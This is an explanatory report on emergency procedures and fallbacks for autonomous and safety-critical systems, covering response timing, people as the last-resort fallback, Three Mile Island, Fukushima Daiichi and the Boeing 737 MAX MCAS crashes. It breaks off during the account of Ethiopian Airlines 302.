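# Emergency procedures and fallbacks for autonomous systems where failure is dangerous

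## What an emergency response has to do

An autonomous system, such as an autopilot, a driverless taxi or a share-trading program, does a job without a person directing each step. An emergency response is what the system and the people around it do once normal operation has failed or is about to fail. Two emergency responses took place on 20 December 2025. Near Denver, an aircraft that had lost cabin pressure flew to an airport and landed under the control of its emergency system, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). In San Francisco, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road after a blackout put out the traffic lights, as Fortune (2025) reported.

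An *emergency procedure* is the set of steps that people or machines follow once normal operation has failed or is about to. A *fallback* is the simpler system, person or behaviour that takes over when the normal one cannot continue. When a hospital loses mains power, the diesel generator is the fallback, and the list of wards to reconnect first is part of the procedure. A *demand* is an occasion when an emergency function has to work. Demands are rare, which causes much of the difficulty. A generator can stand idle for years and then have to start within seconds.

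In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, the consultant Avi Harel counts a situation as an emergency when recovery is complicated, failure to recover may end in an accident, and the time left before the accident is critically short.

### Stopping and carrying on

For many machines the best response is to stop. A lathe that loses power slows to a stop and is then harmless. Engineers build train brakes so that a loss of air pressure applies them, and stopping on the track is safe enough for most trains, though not for one on fire in a tunnel. A design is *fail-safe* when its faults lead by themselves to a harmless state.

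An aircraft in flight has no safe state to default to, and neither does a cooling system, because the thing it cools keeps producing heat after the pump stops. Such systems need a *fail-operational* design, one that keeps doing its essential work after a fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the control of industrial processes, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that a machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Processes that a person or machine has to stabilise instead are harder to handle.

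Fail-operational design is expensive because a second means of doing the work has to stand ready. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, a NASA paper on how spacecraft deal with faults, gives the example of Cassini, a Saturn probe with two main engines and four reaction wheels to control three axes. Even so, its designers accepted the risk of 18 single failures, including a burst propellant tank, because large design margins made them unlikely. LADEE, a small lunar orbiter, could not afford duplicates, so its engineers looked for parts that could do one another's jobs.

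The same machine may need both kinds of design at different moments. Spacecraft commonly respond to a fault by entering safe mode, a preset state that switches components on or off and from which ground controllers can recover the craft. Bajwa writes that during a critical event, the spacecraft must be able to work through the fault.

Stopping does not always make a driverless taxi safe. When the taxi cannot finish its trip, it has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. Like the lathe, a taxi stopped at the kerb is usually safe, but one stopped across a junction is an obstacle, so whether it has reached a safe state depends on its surroundings. Where neither stopping nor carrying on will protect the people aboard a vehicle, designers may provide a *lifeboat*, a separate refuge or means of escape that keeps them alive after the main system has failed.

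### The chain and its time limit

An emergency response has six steps: detect the fault, tell whoever has to deal with it, decide what to do, act, confirm that the action worked, and recover.

Detecting a fault takes time because sensors are noisy. Fault software commonly waits until a reading has stayed past its limit for a set time, which Bajwa calls persistence. Tighter limits speed up detection but cause more false alarms, and sensor noise sent the Kepler space telescope into safe mode several times. Telling the operator what is wrong then depends on the amount, quality and speed of the information that reaches them. One bad sensor on an airliner can set off a cascade of misleading indications. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, discusses this problem, which an earlier working group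 had raised.

Deciding involves knowing when to stop diagnosing. Chandra and colleagues read 20 incident reports from pilots and found that crews had trouble judging when to give up troubleshooting and plan a diversion. It also involves *authority*, the recognised power to take a given action, such as shutting a system down, without asking anyone first. Authority is separate from ability: software may be able to choose a good response and still lack permission to carry it out. A NASA group's slides, HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), list four arrangements that people can agree on beforehand:

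- auto: the automation acts and informs the operator
- veto: it presents a solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes
- select: it offers options and the operator picks one
- manual: the operator does the task

Confirming that each action took effect can reveal a stuck valve or a command that never arrived. Bainbridge noted that people controlling a process by hand often correct their own slips within seconds because they see the result, but repeat errors in setting up automatic equipment when it gives them too little feedback. Recovery can take far longer than all the earlier steps. Bajwa describes how ground controllers try to recover a spacecraft from safe mode. They first send a direct command, then a new command sequence if that fails, and then a new load of flight software if that fails too.

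All of this has to fit inside the *time available*, the interval between the start of a failure and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. The condition is:

detection time + decision time + action time < time available

Detection time includes the time taken to tell someone with authority, because until that person knows about the fault, it might as well be undetected. The sum excludes recovery and, strictly, confirmation, but a designer who wants a second attempt if the first fails has to allow time for both confirmation and the second attempt. The time available, on the right-hand side, also varies with the situation. Military pilots in a 1979 study that Chandra and colleagues cite almost always ranked total engine failure as urgent, but a pilot flying high and fast has longer to react to it.

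A hypothetical chemical plant shows how the time calculation can go wrong. A vessel normally runs at 70 °C. Its cooling pump stops, and the temperature climbs by 2 °C a minute. At 110 °C the reaction sustains itself and cannot be stopped, so there are 20 minutes to act. The fallback is a valve that floods the vessel with cold liquid and needs three minutes to take effect. It has worked in all 50 tests. Using it ruins the batch, so under company rules only the duty manager can decide to open it.

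The alarm sounds at minute 5, when the vessel reaches 80 °C. The operator needs six minutes to reach the manager and another eight to persuade her that the reading is real. She agrees at minute 19, with the vessel at 108 °C. The valve opens correctly, but the reaction runs away one minute later. The full response needed 22 minutes, including the five before the alarm, and the 50 successful tests had covered only three of them.

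| Arrangement | Detection (min) | Decision (min) | Action (min) | Total (min) | Time to spare (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 5 | 14 | 3 | 22 | −2 |
| Valve works twice as fast | 5 | 14 | 1.5 | 20.5 | −0.5 |
| Alarm sounds at 74 °C | 2 | 14 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| Valve opens at 90 °C unless the operator objects | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Operator may open the valve alone | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

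Better hardware does not save this vessel, and an earlier alarm barely saves it. The earlier alarm also produces more false alarms, and a manager who has taken several of those calls will probably need more than eight minutes of persuading. Moving the authority away from the manager saves the most time but ruins some batches. Aviation made a similar trade long ago. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) quotes the American rule that lets a pilot in command deviate from the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires.

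Suppose a power cut stops the pumps on five vessels at once. This is a *common-cause failure*, one event that disables several safeguards, or many units of a fleet, at the same time. Each decision is as easy as before, but the manager has to take five calls, so the last vessel waits for the other four. Driverless fleets have the same problem when they rely on *remote assistance*, people at a distance who answer a vehicle's questions or propose a path for it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in confirmation requests from the company's vehicles in San Francisco created a backlog and delayed some answers.

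### People as the last resort

Designers of reliable automation often make a person the final fallback. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is the classic argument against relying on that person. She called the problems with this fallback ironies because the automation itself causes them.

When a machine takes over control, operators first lose practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent years watching a machine do it may make the process oscillate. Because these operators are unsure of their manual control, they also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own mistake. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people remember best what they use often.

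The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator called from other work by an alarm starts without that feel, and has to decide on minimal information or spend time gathering more. Reliable automation therefore uses up more of the time limit by making the decision take longer.

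Close human monitoring is not enough, because experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, so they face the hardest cases with less practice than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

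Her paper was a review and an argument, and it reported no new experiment. Later evidence on pilots points the same way. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Au asked 16 Boeing 737 pilots, without warning, for the emergency steps they were supposed to know by heart. The pilots made errors and had trouble picking the right procedure. The sample was small, but the test was far easier than a real emergency, because the pilots were sitting in front of a poster of a flight deck with nothing at stake. Au reported that airline pilots study these steps only before a check every six or twelve months. Military pilots in the 1979 study reviewed theirs at least three times a month.

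Bainbridge argued that when failures unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever the investment, and must not depend on people. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, the process should not be built. One modern approach is *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a trusted backup before the system crosses a limit.

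The counterargument is that people constantly deal with things no designer foresaw, and that hardly anyone counts the occasions. Holbrook and colleagues, writing for NASA, accept that analysts find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, but object that accidents are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Citing an industry working group, they say that malfunctions require the crew to intervene on 20% of flights, and that recovery is seamless in most cases. Chandra and colleagues report the same group's figure more cautiously, as the share of normal flights on which a malfunction counted as a threat to managing the flight path. Either way, a safety estimate for a pilotless aircraft is incomplete if it leaves out the problems pilots correct.

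Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that procedures describe work as somebody imagined it, and that the actual work always differs. In their view, people make up the difference by varying what they do, so engineers who try to train or design that variability away remove what makes the system function. They also cite evidence that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it in a situation its writers did not foresee. Accident data give some support, since Chandra and colleagues cite an analysis that found a significant association between threats from aircraft malfunctions and failure modes that designers had not anticipated.

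The two positions are closer than they look. Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. If malfunctions occur on close to a fifth of flights, the airline pilots in the reply get regular practice at handling them, unlike the idle monitors in her argument. That practice disappears as automation improves. HAT Lab's slides present a steady decline in interventions as a path to full autonomy, but on Bainbridge's reasoning each remaining intervention would fall to someone less ready for it. A person is a reasonable fallback when they have many minutes or hours to act and have stayed in practice. The case for relying on a person is weak when they have only seconds to act or have gone years without needing to intervene, and a designer who does so needs evidence that this particular person can do the job in time.

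### Four questions for any emergency

The same questions apply to a reactor, an airliner, a trading firm or a fleet of taxis:

1. What was known, and by whom? A sensor reading in a log counts for little if it never reached the person who had to decide.
2. Who had authority to act, and whom did they have to ask first?
3. What was the fallback, could it take over within the time available, and could the original fault disable it as well?
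4. What evidence had supported the fallback before the demand came? It may be a full rehearsal, a test of one component, or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sometimes it is only an assumption that somebody would step in.

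## Three Mile Island and the emergency procedures that followed

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. As in any reactor, the radioactive material in its fuel kept producing heat, so water had to keep flowing through the core, which holds the fuel. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods that day. When engineers opened the reactor vessel years later, they found that about half of the core had melted.

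President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that almost all the radioactive iodine had stayed inside the plant. It also found that the operators' errors had turned what should have been a minor incident into an accident, and traced many of those errors to the operators' training, written procedures and control room displays.

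### The valve and the light

When the pumps stopped, pressure rose in the loop of water that cools the core. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed, but failed to close when the pressure dropped. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The same pipe had a second valve, the block valve, which the operators could have closed from the control room at any time.

An indicator light on the panel showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the relief valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators relied on the light and discounted other signs, including a high temperature in the pipe downstream, which they had got used to because the valve had been leaking before the accident. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several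 instruments went off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell far behind and at one point jammed.

The emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 to keep the pressuriser from filling up. The pressuriser is a tank at the top of the coolant loop that controls the pressure by holding steam above water. Their training had conditioned the operators to keep its water level within limits and never let it fill completely, because without the steam they would lose control of the pressure. A high level in the tank normally means that the reactor has plenty of water. But when there is a leak at the top of the tank, the pressure falls, water in the reactor starts to boil, and the steam bubbles push water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing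 water.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. A shift supervisor who had just arrived eventually had the block valve closed. Closing it took moments, and almost all the delay came from the operators not knowing that it needed to be closed.

Other people had known about the problem. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they saw the water level rising. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9 percent power, so nothing serious followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that fuel damage was possible, "perhaps probable", if the same thing happened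 at full power. A Tennessee Valley Authority engineer had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to respond wrongly. No warning reached the plants' operators before the accident.

There was some evidence that the safety equipment would work, but much of it concerned a different kind of accident. Licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks. For such a break, the utility had predicted that hydrogen in the containment building would stay insignificant for weeks, and the NRC had agreed. At Three Mile Island, enough hydrogen formed within ten hours to burn or explode and raise the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch. Filters meant to catch iodine also underperformed, because earlier misuse had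 apparently used up some of their charcoal. The NRC had waived the required test for one set of filters and had no testing requirement for the other.

### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Most emergency procedures at the time were *event-based*. The crew first identified the accident and then followed the steps for it. This works when the accident is on the list and unfolds as expected. It breaks down when two things fail together, or when a wrong reading leads the crew to the wrong procedure. At Three Mile Island, even the right procedure could mislead, because the one for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until somebody closed the block valve.

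After the accident the industry moved to *symptom-based* procedures, in which the crew keeps a few critical functions within limits whatever has gone wrong. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a 1981 review of progress since the accident, described the human role in an accident as maintaining or restoring these critical safety functions. The version for Westinghouse reactors has six: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of coolant. The crew checks them in that order and deals with the most severe problem first.

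The difference shows up in a hypothetical reactor with a leak at the top of its pressuriser. The reactor has just shut down, and its coolant is at 290 °C. Normal pressure is 155 bar, at which water boils at 345 °C. Ten minutes into the leak, the pressure has fallen to 80 bar and the pressuriser has gone from half full to 90 percent full. The event-based manual has one procedure for a leak and another for too much water:

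| Reading | Expected in a leak | Expected with too much water | What the crew sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Falling | Rising | Falling |
| Pressuriser level | Falling | Rising | Rising |
| Instruction for the emergency pumps | Keep running | Cut back | ? |

The readings fit neither procedure, so the crew has to decide which reading to disbelieve. If they trust the level reading, as their training encourages, they cut back the pumps. The pressure keeps falling until, at about 75 bar, the 290 °C coolant reaches its boiling point and the core begins to boil dry.

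A symptom-based procedure has the crew compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point. If the coolant is at 290 °C and 80 bar, where water boils at 295 °C, the margin is 5 °C. Within days of the accident, the NRC told plants of the same design to leave the emergency pumps running until the margin was at least 50 °F (28 °C). Under that rule, if the coolant stays at 290 °C, the crew must leave the pumps on until the pressure is back to about 110 bar, where water boils at 318 °C. The crew follows the same rule whether the problem is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or a faulty level gauge.

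This approach has drawbacks, and it depends on a few readings being correct. The pumps may fill the pressuriser completely and force water out through the relief valves, which makes the pressure harder to control. The crew still has to find and close the leak, though they can do it while the core is covered. They also have to judge whether the conditions for starting or leaving a procedure apply. The limits come from calculations of how a reactor behaves in an accident, so the NRC analysed selected cases itself to check the methods reactor makers were using to write the new procedures.

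### Permission to depart from the licence

An American reactor licence includes technical specifications, a long set of operating limits and required actions. The NRC (1982) acknowledged that its regulations allowed no departure from them under any circumstances, and that companies were understandably reluctant to violate their licences. It gave an example from Three Mile Island, where tanks called accumulators used nitrogen pressure to push water into the reactor. During the accident, operators needed to isolate these tanks to keep nitrogen out of the core, but the technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need. Several simultaneous failures might also put two emergency procedures in conflict, or a routine equipment test might fall due during an emergency.

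All five commissioners supported a change, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memo by the Commission's secretary (Chilk, 1982). The final rule appeared in April 1983 as paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (x) lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. This applies only if no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

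The rule does not require the regulator's consent. An NRC review group had wanted the most senior company and NRC staff available to agree first. The NRC rejected this because consent would amount to amending the licence, and the rule applies only when there is no time for that. It also argued that requiring consent would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, and perhaps to on-site NRC staff who were not qualified to judge the action. The company must telephone the NRC beforehand if time permits, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. The NRC then reviews the decision and takes enforcement action only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances. When there is time to ask, a company can request enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce part of the licence for a set period.

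This is close to the American rule that lets a pilot deviate from flight rules in an emergency, and it has the same weakness. Both permit action without specifying how severe the emergency must be. The NRC admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on this and asked for comments.

The NRC also had to decide who was senior enough to approve a departure. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued in 1982 that the decision belonged to a senior operator because ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft guidance notice, treated the senior operator as the lowest rank that may approve a departure. If more senior company staff are available, the decision passes to them, and the NRC said that they need neither a senior operator's licence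 nor the agreement of somebody who has one. A plant may therefore give the decision to a manager who lacks the knowledge that Gilinsky thought it required. It may also require a senior operator's approval as well as the manager's, which restores that knowledge but makes the decision slower. Either way, somebody with the authority to approve is nearby, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is in any state other than cold shutdown or refuelling.

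Regulators have kept the rule for new kinds of reactor. As of July 2026, the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a separate set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, repeats paragraph (x) almost word for word. It distinguishes plants that depend on operators to limit an accident from plants that are meant to do so without them, but a licensed person has to approve the departure at both.

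### Support centres and exercises

The control room at Three Mile Island filled with people during the accident, and the operators had to answer questions while they ran the plant. In 1981 the NRC published guidance for a *technical support centre* at each plant, a separate room within two minutes' walk of the control room, with space for at least 25 people and its own displays of plant data. Engineers there analyse the accident and take over the telephone calls. Staff at a second centre, further away, handle radiation outside the plant site and work with state and local governments.

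Each site must also hold a full exercise at least every two years, with smaller drills in between. Controllers run a simulated accident without telling the staff in advance how it will unfold. NRC inspectors assess the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses the state and local authorities. Plant staff are assessed partly on speed. They must recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available, then notify the authorities within another 15. These limits address detection and decision, the two steps that took longest in 1979.

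Exercise results can affect whether a reactor keeps running. If the NRC finds that emergency plans no longer give reasonable assurance that people would be protected, and the deficiencies remain after four months, the Commission must decide under the Code of Federal Regulations whether to shut the reactor down. People with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme must also review it regularly. Exercises can still become predictable. In 2011 the NRC began requiring more varied scenarios, partly because staff had learned to expect a large release of radiation at the end of each one. The later section on checking covers how far a passed exercise shows that a response will work.

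### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan had many of these reforms. It had symptom-based procedures, and its managers worked from an earthquake-resistant emergency centre that had opened the year before. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut its outside power, and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), lost cooling at three reactors. The official Japanese investigations reconstructed the sequence at unit 1:

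| Time | Event at unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | Earthquake; the reactor shuts down |
| 14:52 | The isolation condenser starts automatically |
| 15:34 | Operators close one of its valves to slow the cooling |
| About 15:37 | Tsunami; the control room loses nearly all power and readings |
| 18:18 | Some panel lights return; operators reopen valves |
| 18:25 | Operators close a valve again |
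| 21:30 | Operators reopen it |
| About 23:50 | First reading of containment pressure, above the design limit |
| 12 March, 00:06 | The site manager orders preparations for venting |
| About 14:30 | Venting succeeds |
| 15:36 | Hydrogen explosion in the reactor building |
| 19:04 | Seawater injection begins |

The isolation condenser was the fallback for this reactor. It takes steam from the reactor, condenses it in a tank of cold water and lets it run back by gravity, so it needs no pumps, but its valves needed power. Designers had worried about a broken steam pipe and had built the leak detector to fail safe by ordering the valves to close if it lost power. When the flood cut the detector's power, it ordered the valves to close, which shut off the reactor's last cooling system.

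Without panel lights, the operators could not tell whether the condenser was working, and most of them had never seen it run. They looked for steam from the vents on the outside wall, saw some at 18:18, and then saw it stop. They feared that the tank had run dry and closed the valve. The site manager, Masao Yoshida, and his emergency centre did not learn of this. They still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor and worried more about unit 2. Around nine in the evening, a gauge wrongly showed the water level above the fuel, probably because the column of reference water it depended on had boiled away. According to later simulations, the core had already begun to melt. Yoshida did not conclude that the condenser had failed until he received the containment pressure reading shortly before midnight.

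At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima unit 1, people wrongly inferred the state of a piece of equipment from an indirect sign and planned around that inference for hours. The symptom-based procedures could not make up for this at Fukushima. They let a crew act without knowing the cause of an accident, but they still required readings of temperature, pressure and water level, and they assumed that the instruments would have power.

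Venting means releasing gas from the containment building, and some radiation with it, before the pressure breaks the building open. Venting took more than 14 hours from Yoshida's order. TEPCO had no procedure for opening the vent valves without electricity, so staff had to work one out from drawings by torchlight. They also waited for confirmation that nearby residents had left. By then the radiation near the valves was high. The first team opened one valve by hand, the next had to turn back, and workers later opened the other valve with a borrowed compressor. The late diagnosis used up time and also made venting harder, since the valves would have been easier to reach the evening before.

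By the afternoon of 12 March the site's fresh water was running out, so Yoshida had seawater pumped in from 19:04, although seawater ruins a reactor. About 20 minutes later a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned and told him to stop, because the prime minister had not yet approved it and officials were discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. TEPCO's head office agreed that he should stop. Yoshida quietly told the person in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give, then announced a halt in the videoconference while the pumping continued.

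Most accounts reasonably treat Yoshida's disobedience as sound judgement, since the core had no other source of water. How much it helped is less clear, because TEPCO later found that part of the water from the fire engines had drained into other equipment. The allocation of authority failed, because the right action depended on a manager deceiving his superiors, who could not plan correctly while they believed the pumps were off. The investigation commission of Japan's parliament criticised the prime minister's office for interfering with the chain of command. An American plant in the same position would have had paragraph (x), and the NRC's 1982 argument against requiring its own consent applies closely to this telephone call. However, the American rule does not stop a company's executives from overruling the people on site. Under the NRC's reading, the decision passes up the company's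 chain of command when more senior people are available.

The opposite problem occurred at unit 3. Early on 13 March, operators shut off a cooling system that they feared was about to fail, and Yoshida learned of it more than an hour later. The replacement could not push water into the reactor until the crew lowered the pressure, and the batteries for the pressure-lowering valves were nearly flat. The reactor went without water for over six hours.

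### Portable equipment and the current rules

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power and of normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site. Plants responded with a three-stage strategy. For the first hours, they rely on installed equipment such as batteries. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators kept in protected storage on site. Finally, two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, send heavier equipment, which is meant to arrive within about a day.

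The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned these orders, and another on instruments for spent fuel pools, into a general regulation, section 50.155. The regulation covers events worse than the *design-basis* events that a plant's permanent safety systems have to withstand. It extends the symptom-based idea from procedures to hardware by requiring that the plant be able to maintain or restore core cooling, spent fuel cooling and containment, whichever disaster strikes. The equipment has to serve all the reactors on a site at once, which addresses the common-cause failure at Fukushima.

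The regulation requires plants to train staff in these strategies but not to hold drills, which the 2015 proposal would have required. In 2019 the commissioners also voted, with two dissenting, to remove a requirement to protect the equipment against newly estimated flood and earthquake hazards. These omissions weaken the evidence that the fallback would work. Tests of the pumps alone do not show how long a tired crew would take to tow one past debris and connect it in the dark.

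The rules are now under revision. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that officials said in March 2026 that they were on course to meet the 23 November deadline. The NRC (2026) announced a package of changes to reactor licensing on 1 July. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that the changes would also affect emergency preparedness programmes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the rules, gives 16 July as the date of publication, and its July timeline listed the final version for 29 December, after the deadline.

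The NRC has proposed adding formal definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. The slides for the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* distinguish the two by how often the initiating event occurs. For a hazard rare enough to count as beyond-design-basis, a plant may be able to rely on portable pumps and staff to connect them instead of permanent systems.

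Frequency is a sensible basis for planning for accidents if the estimates are good, and using it better might have helped in 1979. A 1974 study for the NRC's predecessor had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks that licensing concentrated on. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected, given more than 400 reactor-years of American operation. The frequency of rare natural events is harder to estimate, as Fukushima shows. TEPCO had prepared the site for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but the company considered the figure too speculative to act on while it sought further study. The tsunami three years later was roughly 13 to 15 metres high.

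## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots would step in

Boeing overestimated how quickly pilots would respond to a fault in its 737 MAX airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, one faulty sensor set off an automatic function that pushed the nose down. Boeing relied on the crew as the fallback and expected them to recognise the problem and stop it within seconds.

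### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

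Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser themselves, which is called *trimming*, until the aircraft holds its attitude without any force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is badly out of trim, the pilot has to keep pulling on the column, and eventually the elevators cannot compensate.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped with both investigations. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so one bad reading could trigger it.

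In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

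The limit applied to each activation, not to the total. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go of the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, by up to the full 2.5 degrees, and it could do this after every correction.

The Ethiopian aircraft took off with its stabiliser at 5.6 units. One unit is one degree, 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. Two full MCAS activations with almost no correction in between would leave the stabiliser at 0.6. When Indonesian investigators let MCAS activate twice in a simulator without correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

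Boeing had already built a more cautious version for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

### Why pilots did not know about it

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, according to the House committee, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to an email, emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the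 redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he asked.

Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know the cause, because the existing procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, one that keeps moving without a command, would deal with the effect. This resembles the symptom-based approach in nuclear plants, but it works only if crews can recognise the symptom. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS might attribute its movements to the speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically. The MAX also had an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but Business Jet Traveler reported that it did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet.

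### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor on its left side that read 21 degrees too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) found that the test at installation had missed the fault. On the first flight with the new sensor, from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain eventually noticed and switched off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

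That crew knew the sensor had been replaced, which KNKT thought may have helped them, according to FlightGlobal. They also had the advantage of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Afterwards they reported some of the faults, but not the stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

The next flight left Jakarta the following morning. At 06:20:33 local time the first officer called for the captain to raise the nose. Two seconds later the captain's *stick shaker* started, vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was about to stall, and it continued for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds of his call, the first officer also reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

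At 06:21:37 the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer did not respond. He searched for the written checklist, at one point told the captain there was none, and found it at 06:25:17.

The flaps finished retracting at 06:22:33, and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain trimmed back and asked for the flaps to be extended again. This stopped MCAS, which could not act with the flaps out, though the crew apparently did not know that. At 06:24:52 the flaps began to retract again, and they were fully up 35 seconds later. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the second retraction.

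From 06:25:27 MCAS activated every 10 to 20 seconds, and the captain countered it each time. Meanwhile the first officer read through the airspeed checklist and answered controllers, who kept giving the crew new headings. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabiliser. Near the end the captain handed control to the first officer, who countered MCAS with less trim each time, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

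MCAS had acted more than 20 times in six minutes. By countering it, the captain gained far more than a few seconds, but this work probably left him little attention for finding the cause.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the MAX flight manual, with instructions for pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cut-out switches off for the rest of the flight. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, passed on instructions from Boeing but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

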